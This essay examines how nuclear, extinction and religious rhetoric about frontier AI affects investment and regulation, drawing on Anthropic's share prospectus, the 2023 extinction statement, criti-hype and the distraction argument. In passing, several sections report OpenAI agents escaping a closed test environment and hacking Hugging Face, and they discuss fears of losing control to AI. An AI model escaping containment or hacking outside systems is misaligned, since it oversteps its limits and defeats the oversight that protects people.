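# Nuclear, existential and religious rhetoric about frontier AI: its effects on investors and regulators

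## What people say about frontier AI, and the terms needed to study it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. People who build, study, report on and regulate these models often describe them in the language of nuclear weapons, human extinction or religion. Critics argue that this language attracts capital and steers regulation in the companies' favour. Others take it as a sincere warning, and some think it backfires on the industry. The effects of the language are a separate subject from the dangers of the technology, although people usually argue about both at once.

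In its share offering in the autumn of 2026, Anthropic presented advanced AI as both a possible benefit and a possible danger to humanity. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document US law requires before a company first sells stock to the public, gives the company's purpose as responsible work on advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". In the same document, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that advanced AI without enough safeguards and oversight could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Ortutay reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). The company acknowledged that people inside it share this worry, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

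Such passages appear in a list of risk factors, the dangers to the business that a company must disclose to people buying its shares. By Ortutay's count, Anthropic's list took up 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for its rival SpaceX. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to "such existential extremes". The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained instead that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played the danger down to sound like a normal company. Both descriptions seem fair, since the language is extreme for a share prospectus but mild compared with what some of Anthropic's own researchers say. It is also weak evidence of motive either way, because a company that hid a danger it knew about would risk being sued.

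### Three framings and the people who use them

Weapons framing presents AI as a weapon or strategic military asset, most often by comparing it with nuclear arms. In September 2026 Chris Murphy, a Democratic US senator, said AI developers were running a "blind race to build a death machine first", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Murphy was responding to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives".

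Existential framing presents AI chiefly as a possible cause of human extinction or loss of control. The term existential risk is a little wider, because it also covers any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a world dictatorship that people survived but could never overthrow. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, said in September 2026, in support of Coxon, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* adds that Hubinger thought the risk from current models, which Anthropic was selling, was low, and feared instead a future superintelligence that would arise once AI systems helped to build ever more capable successors. People who repeat the remark often omit this qualification.

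Religious framing presents AI in terms of gods, demons, salvation or apocalypse. Its best-known example comes from Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX: "With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon." *'With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) republished the line as a quotation of the day, but The MIT Press Reader's *A Demon in a Box?* recounts that Musk was already making the comparison in the 2010s. By December 2026, Musk was also describing humans as gods. "To Optimus, we are the gods," he said of Tesla's humanoid robot in a podcast preview covered by IBTimes UK's *'To Optimus, We Are the Gods'* (2026), and he suggested that people might come to worship AI.

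Other executives dislike this way of talking. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, warned in October 2026 that giving AI "religious force" was a "real safety issue" (IBTimes UK, *Sam Altman Repudiates Ascribing 'Religious Force' to AI*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta mocked competitors by saying it was almost as if "they think they're creating God or something" (The Christian Post, *What are tech moguls saying about AI, AGI and 'creating God'*). Critics of the industry also use religious language. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) attacks technology "prophets" for claiming that God-like AI is inevitable and that only its makers can keep humanity safe from it.

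The speakers have different interests. Executives have shares or products to sell. Researchers may have jobs and reputations to lose, or a field to promote. Campaigners, mostly at nonprofits, want to change policy, and officials want to pass laws and win votes. The officials differ in their politics. Axios notes that Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who argues loudly for beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" in the same week that Murphy spoke of a death machine.

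Journalists also supply some of the imagery. In AP's (2025) profile of Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research on neural networks underlies current AI, the reporter compared him to "a modern-day prophet". Hinton's own remark, in National Catholic Reporter's *How Silicon Valley is using religious language to talk about AI*, was that religion "will be in trouble if we create other beings", which is a prediction about religion and does not describe AI as a god. A researcher who only counted religious words in news coverage would treat the two statements as the same. In September 2026, weeks before Anthropic published its risk factors, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) presented its business staff's own attempt at writing risk factors.

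### The extinction statement of May 2023

The most influential piece of existential framing is the 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released on 30 May 2023. It reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..."

*A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement by the day of its release. They included the heads of three leading developers: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, also signed, as did Bill Gates, the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu and Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs. So did Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award,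 computing's highest prize, with Yann LeCun for work on neural networks. LeCun, who then led Meta's AI research, had not signed by that day, and no leader of Meta signed.

The organisers deliberately kept the sentence short. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, told Roose that a long list of possible interventions "dilutes the message", and that a single line could unite experts who disagreed about the particular risks or the remedies. Readers can therefore infer from a signature that someone ranked the danger highly, but not what that person wanted done. Some signatories had separate proposals. Altman and two colleagues had suggested an international body for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Altman favoured government licences for makers of the largest models.

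The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war mattered because it suggested how large an unfamiliar danger was and how to respond to it. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hendrycks said that the world had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and that AI called for "the same level of effort". He asked for the kind of conversation that "nuclear scientists were having before the creation of the atomic bomb". The comparison with pandemics also suggested that governments should build institutions before a disaster draws public attention. People expect states to handle both dangers, so the comparison made AI look like a matter for governments more than for company policy. The organisers' headline went further than the statement itself. The signatories had put AI "alongside" nuclear war as a priority, but the headline announced a risk "on Scale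 with Nuclear War", a claim about magnitude that was not in the text they signed.

*Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on the forum LessWrong, said the aim was to move such risks further into the "overton window", the range of ideas people can voice in public without seeming absurd. Sceptics answered that the technology was too immature to threaten humanity's existence. They worried more about immediate harms, meaning those AI already causes, such as bias, fraud, misinformation and job loss. Many critics also make a claim researchers call the distraction hypothesis, that existential framing draws attention away from immediate harms. The press release tried to forestall that objection by calling for action on immediate harms too, but only evidence about audiences can show whether they attend to both.

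### Terms for describing a response

A framing effect is a change in opinion caused by which aspect of a subject a message stresses. Suppose two groups read about the same AI model, but one group's text stresses extinction and the other's stresses biased hiring. If the first group is then more supportive of a government licence, and the groups do not otherwise differ, the difference in support is a framing effect.

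Salience is how important people consider an issue compared with others. It is easy to confuse with belief. The Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said AI threatens humanity's future. This result measures belief but not salience, because a person can hold that view and still vote based on rent and hospital waiting times.

Regulatory attention means the time and action officials give an issue through speeches, hearings, new bodies, bills and rules. A senator can post a sentence in a minute, while a binding rule can take years, so a rise in speeches is weak evidence that rules will follow. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation serves the regulated industry, or some firms in it, instead of the public. A licence so expensive that only the three largest developers could obtain one might be an example. Altman's support for licences has raised that suspicion,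 but a rule can suit a company and also protect the public, so a company's support for a rule doesn't establish capture. Establishing it requires examining what the rule does and whom it benefits.

Finally, p(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Nolan gives Amodei's figure as 10 to 25 percent, with no time limit. Hubinger's was above 10 percent within the next decade, so the two are not directly comparable. These numbers are expert judgements, because there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate. They matter for the study of rhetoric mainly as statements by influential people.

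### Truth, sincerity and effect

Arguments about this rhetoric usually mix three questions: whether the warning is true, whether the speaker believes it, and what effects it has. For example, a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* called talk of existential risk fearmongering, and said that the image of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". The philosopher Huw Price replied in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it needs to be before people should take it seriously. That is a good reply to anyone who dismisses the danger, but it doesn't address *Nature*'s claim about investment, which could be true even if the danger deserves attention.

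Price's main example shows that a warning can be true and sincere and still fail. In January 1986 engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster rockets' rubber seals for the space shuttle *Challenger*, concluded that the weather was too cold for a safe launch. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had warned of "a catastrophe of the highest order" in a memo months before. The engineers argued for hours, and Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay. After NASA officials objected, the managers overruled their engineers, and the shuttle exploded after launch, killing all seven crew. An executive could also privately think extinction talk is nonsense, repeat it to impress investors, and succeed in raising money, and the danger might still turn out to be real.

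Sincerity is hard to establish from words alone. *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream* (Garfinkle, 2026) quotes Coxon, who wrote on resigning, "This is not a marketing stunt." Anyone can make such a denial, but leaving the job presumably required a sacrifice, so the resignation is better evidence. Private statements also help. Hendrycks described the 2023 statement to Roose as a "coming-out" for leaders who had voiced their fears only in private. That would count against the idea that they invented those fears for the public, though Hendrycks had organised the statement and was not a neutral witness.

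A developer can be sincere and still have a commercial motive. Samuel Marks, another research lead at Anthropic, said in a personal capacity that developers believe their technology could cause extinction and that commercial pressure is one reason they continue, City AM reported. When companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions to speed development, critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing", according to Axios. Both charges are about the speaker, but a warning can raise a company's value or bring a strict law on the company whether or not it is sincere.

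### What a causal claim needs

Saying that a warning caused an investment or a law means comparing what happened with what would have happened if nobody had given the warning and everything else had been the same. The second case never happened, so researchers have to find a substitute for it.

Coxon's resignation shows why this is difficult. The warning drew 142 million views on X, and within two days members of Congress were calling for new rules. But Axios observed that Amodei and others had been saying similar things for years without any such response. Garfinkle reports several explanations for the difference. OpenAI's AI agents had recently escaped a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and people were already anxious about data centres and jobs. Circumstances had changed much more than the message, which suggests that they explain much of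 the response. Isolating the effect of Coxon's warning would require comparing what happened with a September 2026 in which the Hugging Face incident occurred but Coxon gave no warning.

The 22-word statement from 2023 raises the same problem. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had met President Biden and Vice President Harris earlier that month, and Altman had already asked a Senate subcommittee for regulation. Official interest was rising before the statement appeared, so anyone who simply counted speeches before and after it would wrongly attribute an existing trend to the statement.

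Randomised experiments provide the missing comparison most directly. Researchers randomly assign some people to read an extinction message and others to read something else, so that on average the groups differ only in the message. However, researchers usually measure survey answers rather than share purchases or legislative votes. An event study measures how prices move around a dated event, compared with how they would otherwise be expected to move. It works best when the event is a surprise and no other important news arrives at the same time. Studies of legislators can help if some received a message and others, similar in party and district, did not. Polls, textual analysis and case reports seldom include such a comparison. They can establish what people said, how many believed it and the order of events, which sometimes rules out a cause. For example, a speech cannot explain a bill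 that officials had finished drafting the month before.

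## Why frightening claims might attract money or rules

Testing whether a warning affected investment or law requires some idea of how it could have done so, because different mechanisms leave different evidence. Critics and defenders of the AI companies have offered five explanations. Frightening claims may advertise a product's power to investors, justify rules that burden rivals, draw attention away from immediate harms, express what the speakers believe, or backfire on the speakers. Several of these explanations can apply to the same company at once.

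### Danger as a sign of capability

A company that spends enormous sums on AI needs investors to believe that the technology is very powerful, and warning that it could end civilisation makes it sound powerful. Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, puts the inference this way in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*: "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails". Serazio thinks such warnings help sell AI whether or not the speakers intend it, and does not accuse them of lying.

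The idea predates the warnings of 2026. In spring 2023, Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* argued that talk of superintelligence appeals to future employees as well as investors. The AI researcher Andrew Ng claimed more narrowly, in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, that "a few enterprising entrepreneurs", whom he did not name, had used supposed dangers to interest investors.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) distinguishes ordinary hype, which fades when a product disappoints, from "deep hype", which promises a transformation of civilisation at no fixed date. Nobody can show that such a promise has failed, and predictions of catastrophe sustain the excitement as well as predictions of abundance do. The paper draws on public statements by industry leaders and has no data on why investors invested, so it explains how this language could attract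 money but doesn't show that it did. It also assumes that human-level general AI is technically infeasible, which has become less plausible since 2025.

If this explanation is right, companies should talk about danger when they address buyers and investors, and doing so should attract money. The evidence from advertising is mixed. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes of empowerment and efficiency in adverts that offered help with book clubs and children's fan letters. But *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) describes an allusion to catastrophe in a commercial about asking "hard questions".

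### What a warning can tell an investor

A firm's warning that its models could be catastrophic should raise a careful investor's estimate of its capability only if leading firms are more likely than laggards to issue such warnings. Suppose an investor gives a firm a 30% chance of having leading capability, and 80% of both leaders and laggards issue these warnings. Among 100 similar firms, 24 leaders and 56 laggards would issue one. Leaders make up 24 of those 80 firms, which is still 30%, so the investor learns nothing about the firm's capability from its warning. The same holds for any other rate that leaders and laggards share.

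Now suppose the firm does something costly that 50% of leaders would do but only 5% of laggards. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives:

P(leader | act) = (0.30 × 0.50) / (0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.15 / 0.185 ≈ 81%

The estimate rises sharply when a firm acts because leaders are ten times as likely as laggards to act. The cost of the gesture matters only if it changes that ratio. If laggards made an expensive gesture as often as leaders did, the estimate would stay at 30%. When a firm does not act, the estimate falls to about 18%, since half of leaders would have acted but hardly any laggards would have.

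Any firm can post a warning on social media for free. Keeping a finished model from paying customers means giving up revenue, which a lagging firm that is struggling to keep its customers can less easily afford. But a firm that says it is withholding a model because it is too dangerous to sell gives up nothing if the model does not exist or nobody would have bought it. An investor would therefore want outside evidence of what the model can do and how much customers would have paid.

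Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied this idea to AI in a 2023 policy brief, which defines costly signals as statements or actions that the sender cannot back down from without political, reputational or monetary loss. Some signals, such as a public promise to test models, tie the sender's hands. Sunk costs, such as building test facilities, are part of the commitment from the start, while installment costs continue into the future. The sender pays reducible costs, such as investment in models whose workings people can interpret, up front but can recover some of the money later.

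Holding back a model most resembles an installment cost, because the firm loses sales for as long as it waits. Anthropic did something like this when it held back its first Claude model until another company had released a similarly capable product. But CSET was writing about judging intentions, while the investor in the example wants to judge capability, and a small firm with strong scruples might also hold back a mediocre model.

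A warning that takes no effort to make could still attract money by raising investors' estimates of what leading in AI is worth. The value of a stake in an AI firm depends on both the firm's chance of leading and the value of leading. After hearing a warning, an investor may still put the firm's chance at 30% but come to believe that the winner will control something far more valuable than office software. In that case, rivals' valuations should rise along with the speaker's, whereas a signal of capability should mainly benefit the firm that sent it.

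### Criti-hype

People with nothing to sell can also spread a vendor's claims. Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined "criti-hype" for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype", a definition quoted in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). Such a critic accepts a vendor's claims about its product's power and then presents that power as the danger.

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) recounts Vinsel's example of disinformation research. Some researchers warned that recommendation algorithms could control what people bought or how they voted, though the algorithms had little ability to do either. Techdirt recalls the journalist Joseph Bernstein making the same point about Facebook. Alarming claims that targeted messages had swung the Brexit vote and the 2016 US election also made Facebook look to advertisers as if it could persuade anyone of anything.

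Criti-hype can lead to poor regulation as well as free publicity. Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, discusses Jeff Merkley, a US senator who feared that governments would use emotion-recognition software to pick out dissidents in public with great accuracy. Sharma objects that the software cannot reliably read emotions. A law written to address Merkley's fear might stop police from using the software at protests but leave employers free to use it on job applicants. It would also support the sellers' claim that the software works.

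Recent writers have stretched the term to cover warnings from inside the industry. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the British campaign Pull the Plug, defines it as hyperbolic self-criticism that promotes a technology's power. The critics Vinsel described were outsiders who repeated the sellers' claims by mistake. A company's researcher may hold shares in it, so the newer usage implies a financial motive that the original did not.

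The charge also holds only if the claimed power is exaggerated. Sharma could argue this from research on emotions and facial expressions, but it is harder to argue about frontier AI. Jones wrote in October 2026 that the industry's warnings, including loss of control, had not come true, but OpenAI's agents had already hacked Hugging Face by then. Although the hack was far less serious than extinction, someone who worries about extinction is responding to an event and not just to a sales pitch.

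### Rules that burden rivals

Frightening claims might also be profitable by leading to legislation. If a safety rule cost every developer $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $10 million would spend half. The large company could gain more than it spent if the rule drove competitors out of business. Warnings of catastrophe would help persuade lawmakers that such a rule was worth its cost.

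In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also held the company chiefly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups. Amodei rejected the charge, and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Sacks is a venture capitalist, so he had his own interest in how regulation affects start-ups.

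Ng had made a similar complaint about companies that train large models, and was especially concerned about burdens on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He added that some people who push for safety laws hope to sell compliance services afterwards. Ng disclosed that he strongly supports open source, and cautioned that it is hard to tell what motivates a particular person.

The accusation that a company is using fear against its rivals can be tested against the rules it supports. Such a company should support requirements that small or open developers cannot meet, and oppose those that fall mainly on itself. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models, does not fit this pattern well. Its main duties would have fallen on the biggest developers, and Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed it. But fixed costs can still hurt a small company that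 grows past a threshold, and open-weight developers feared liability for what others did with their models, so the accusation may hold for some rules but not others.

### Distraction from immediate harms

The distraction hypothesis depends on officials having limited time for AI. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, applies it to the spring of 2023, when European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and discussing discrimination and deepfakes. Kayser-Bril argues that executives pointed to future catastrophe to make present problems look small and to suggest that only they could control their creations. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, makes a similar complaint about the neglect of environmental damage.

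Academics may be distracted as well. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises Vinsel's later complaint that scholars who denounce the harms of technology often choose to study fashionable inventions that hardly anyone uses yet.

An obvious reply to these accusations is that most industries deny their dangers, and that tobacco companies would have tried frightening the public if it were good for business. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport shows how odd the AI companies' warnings are by imagining Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist.

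Kayser-Bril accepts that the behaviour is new but argues that it serves an old purpose, delaying regulation. In December 1953, American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research, which delayed regulation. The nuclear industry, too, always played down the risk of catastrophe. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies instead delay regulation by drawing attention away from documented harms and towards potential ones. The comparison with trucks also leaves out the appeal to investors, because an AI system able to overpower humanity would have to be extraordinarily capable, whereas catching fire only makes a truck worse.

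This answer shows that the strategy could make sense, but not that anyone adopted it. Kayser-Bril thinks executives more likely noticed how well the story worked than secretly agreed on it. The answer also doesn't explain Meta's behavior. Meta had a large AI business and every reason to want weaker rules, yet its leaders did not sign the 2023 extinction statement, and Zuckerberg mocked competitors' grand talk.

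### The Distraction Argument, premise by premise

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned the hypothesis into a formal argument so that they could check each step:

1. Discourse about existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - (a) it increases hype and investment in AI;
   - (b) technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while advocating self-regulation;
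   - (c) AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
   - (d) political leaders aim their legislative proposals at possible future AI.
2. If the discourse has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today.

The conclusion is that the discourse does distract from those harms. It follows if both premises are true, so the dispute is about the premises. Risto Uuk, the second author, lists an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on existential risk and published the March 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. The institute therefore has a stake in the answer. Readers can check the reasoning themselves, but the connection is relevant, particularly where the paper relies on a judgement about how much evidence exists.

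Swoboda and colleagues accept that investment in AI and warnings about it grew together. Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, rose almost eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion. But they write that there is "no evidence" that the warnings caused the increase. Their simpler explanation is that ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022, attracted the money, and rapid development then led to more concern. If so, investment and warnings would have risen together even if the warnings had no effect on investors.

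Belsunces Gonçalves dates the largest early deal, Microsoft's $10 billion partnership with OpenAI, to January 2023. The Future of Life Institute's letter followed in March and the Center for AI Safety's statement in May, so neither document can have caused the deal.

Existential framing began before 2023, so "no evidence" is too strong. Jacobin, drawing on Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, reports that fear of extinction was part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015, and that Elon Musk, an early backer, said AI could make humanity extinct. OpenAI later built ChatGPT, so fear may have helped to produce the product that Swoboda and colleagues offer as the alternative cause. This does not establish the sales-pitch theory, because OpenAI began as a nonprofit and its backers seem to have acted out of fear, not because they thought dangerous AI would be profitable.

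Swoboda and colleagues also did not examine investors' decisions, so they did not show that warnings had no effect. Warnings could have added to the boom even if ChatGPT explains most of it. Swoboda and colleagues' conclusion is best read as saying that the critics' claim about investment in 2023 is unproven, which seems right.

They reject the other three effects mostly with examples. They say executives are prominent because they already have power and resources, and that many who signed the 2023 statement do not share the executives' interests. Against the claim that companies steer discussion towards the future, they cite Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who called biased images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. On legislation, they point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, and that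 President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement.

These examples show that leaders don't attend only to the future. They are weaker evidence against the claim that leaders attend to the present less than they otherwise would. A company can fix an embarrassing product and still use its meetings with legislators to discuss superintelligence. Newsom signed a deepfake bill, but other bills may have gone unwritten because nobody had time for them.

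The paper's main objection to the second premise is that attention is not fixed. Concern about extinction can lead people to consider other risks, and some rules address both. The paper concedes that priorities sometimes compete. For example, cleaning biased and toxic material out of training data might be urgent for someone worried about present harms but useless to someone worried about extinction. The paper concludes that the discourse might cause some distraction, though not necessarily a significant amount.

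That concession matters more than the formal refutation. The argument, as Swoboda and colleagues write it, fails if any one of its four effects is missing. A critic could drop three and claim only that extinction talk takes up some of the time legislators would have given to biased hiring software. How much time it takes up has to be measured, and the randomised experiments on public opinion are a small-scale attempt to measure this.

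### Sincere warning

The simplest explanation is that people warn of catastrophe because they expect one. In the essay that provoked Sacks's accusation, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. Even hostile observers often accept that such statements are sincere. Richard Seymour, writing in Jacobin, does not doubt that Hubinger and the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 believe what they say.

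Newport argues that sincerity would make the companies look worse. If they believe their products could destroy humanity, he writes, the only moral response is to stop at once and try to stop every other laboratory. Otherwise, in his view, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. Many developers believe that less careful people will build the technology anyway, so it is better to build it first. Newport considers this argument and rejects it. It is convenient for anyone who wants to keep building, and it may be wrong, but people can sincerely believe it.

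If this explanation is right, speakers should have voiced their fears before they had anything to sell. Altman did so in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, when he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In 2016 he described keeping guns, gold, antibiotics and gas masks in case the world ended. Techdirt retells this story to mock him, but it also suggests he was sincere, since he is unlikely to have bought these things to impress investors. By late 2023, when OpenAI was valuable and governments were considering regulation, Altman said he did not expect extinction. He may have changed his mind, or the warnings may have become bad for business. If they had still helped him raise money, he would have had reason to make them stronger.

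Incentives can also shape what people sincerely believe. Ng describes people who begin with mild warnings, receive attention and praise, become more alarmist, and then feel bound to stay consistent. Testing their honesty would not reveal that rewards had helped form their opinions.

### Backlash against the speaker

Frightening people can also be a commercial mistake. Swoboda and colleagues argue that companies would run a serious risk by using existential framing to avoid regulation, because worried officials and voters would probably demand more rules now. If that is right, we would expect strict proposals to follow prominent warnings, and the resulting rules to bind the companies that gave the warnings.

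Jones instead expects people to stop listening. In this view, repeated predictions of disaster make the public suspicious, and people may conclude that the companies are hiding everyday harms such as copyright theft. If this were happening, trust would fall in the speakers, and perhaps in anyone else who raises the same danger. Jones gives no survey evidence that it has happened.

Anthropic's quarrel with Sacks is a more concrete case. Lee (2025), in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, describes Sacks's post as an escalation of frustration that had been building for months. A company that sells to governments has little to gain from a public fight with the White House, so the episode is evidence against the idea that frightening claims reliably win official favour. It is less clear that such claims caused the quarrel. Sacks objected to state regulation as well as to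 Clark's essay, and might have attacked a more optimistic company that lobbied for the same laws.

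## Comparisons with nuclear weapons and with religion

What a speaker compares AI with may affect whether a frightening claim attracts investment, leads to regulation or backfires. Someone who compares AI with nuclear weapons may mean at least four things: that AI could do as much harm, that states are racing to build it, that it needs similar institutions, or that governments should control AI chips as they control uranium. An objection to one of these claims often doesn't refute the others. For instance, AI's many civilian uses make it hard to ban, but they don't show that it is safe.

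### Scale of harm

The extinction statement of May 2023 is the best-known comparison of the scale of AI risk with that of nuclear war. Musk went further and said that AI poses a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons (Klyman and Piliero, *AI and the A-bomb*, 2024). OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (22 May 2023), by Altman and co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, made a milder comparison. It gave nuclear energy, rather than nuclear weapons, as the usual example of a technology so risky that society cannot simply react to accidents.

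That reason for acting early does apply to AI. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) argues that the two technologies are alike in their consequences rather than their physics, because both could fail irreversibly. But while everyone knew after August 1945 what an atomic bomb did to a city, experts still disagree about whether AI could cause anything comparable. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and several of them identify this lack of agreement as a main difference. AI agents' intrusion into Hugging Face in 2026 alarmed Congress, but the harm was not comparable to that at Hiroshima. Mentioning the two dangers together may lead listeners to think that they are equally well established.

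In February 2024 two security researchers, Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack, criticised the comparison on different grounds in *Today’s AI Threat*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They argued that the comparison rests on an early Cold War picture of nuclear war as one sudden, total event. Later work drew attention to nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests far from the fighting. Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack think AI does harm in this slower and less predictable way, through disinformation, polarisation and fake media. They also fear that all-or-nothing thinking could reproduce some of the most dangerous habits of the arms race.

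Their argument is more convincing about how the harm would happen than about how large it would be, because a nuclear winter might kill more people than the explosions. It also applies better to people who describe AI as a bomb than to those who signed the 2023 statement, which doesn't mention speed.

### A race between states

On 19 November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the most explicit call for a race. MeriTalk reported that the first of the commission's 32 recommendations was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every mental task. The aim was to surpass anything China had created, according to The Washington Times (2024). A freelance journalist objected in the Obsolete Newsletter that the commission was calling for a militarised race on "threadbare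 evidence".

The history of the Manhattan Project partly supports that objection. The United States began the project largely out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, but Allied investigators later found that the German programme was nowhere near one. A government can also underestimate a rival, however, and in AI China is plainly a real one. Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI’s Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026) reports that the head of Google DeepMind, speaking at Davos in January 2026, put China only months behind the United States.

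The nuclear comparison therefore holds for rivalry between great powers, but "arms race" does not describe all of that rivalry well. Hatz found that scholars tend to reject the term because AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, although they accept that countries could have an arms race in military AI. Many prefer "technology race". One model in the review, by Stafford and colleagues, combines features of a nuclear arms race and a patent race. In it, spending more on safety can increase the danger, because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. The race is particularly dangerous when competitors are nearly level.

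Ownership also differs. The US government owned the Manhattan Project, but Klyman and Piliero note that in 2023 companies built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two. A president who wanted to speed up or stop American AI would have to pay, persuade or compel private firms.

By November 2025 the label had a looser meaning. President Trump's executive order launching the Genesis Mission (White House, 2025) called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The mission, under the Department of Energy, was to use AI to speed up scientific discovery. McKenzie (2025), in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*, reported that officials also compared it to the Apollo programme. Since the Manhattan Project was secret and military and Apollo was neither, the officials seem to have meant mainly that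 the effort would be large and urgent.

### Agencies and licences

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. In a May 2023 post, OpenAI said that superintelligence would probably need "something like an IAEA". The new agency would inspect and audit any project above a threshold of capability or computing power, test its safety and limit its deployment. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would need no licence. The agency would focus on existential risk and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries.

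Three weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said he would favour an AI agency "inspired by what the International Atomic Energy Agency is today", VOA reported. He cited the developers' own warnings as a reason, telling reporters that the alarm bells were "loudest from the developers who designed it" and that "we must take those warnings seriously" (Port Stephens Examiner). This is unusually direct evidence that the warnings reached a senior official and that he found them useful in argument, though he might have taken the same position without them.

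Guterres also proposed a weaker body than OpenAI did. Addressing the Security Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023, he cited two other models, the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews research. According to the United Nations' account of the speech, the new body would gather expertise and support joint research. The account mentions no power to inspect anyone's computers. People could therefore agree that the world needed "an IAEA for AI" and still disagree about what the agency should do.

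An agency inspecting AI would have a harder job than the IAEA. Klyman and Piliero explain that a country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, so inspectors have specific activities to look for. AI has no such line between peaceful and dangerous uses. A system that helps chemists design medicines might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent, and software is easier to hide than a reactor. The IAEA has also struggled. Quartz points out that North Korea joined in 1974 and left twenty years later, and that budget cuts have made it hard for the agency to keep up with inspections.

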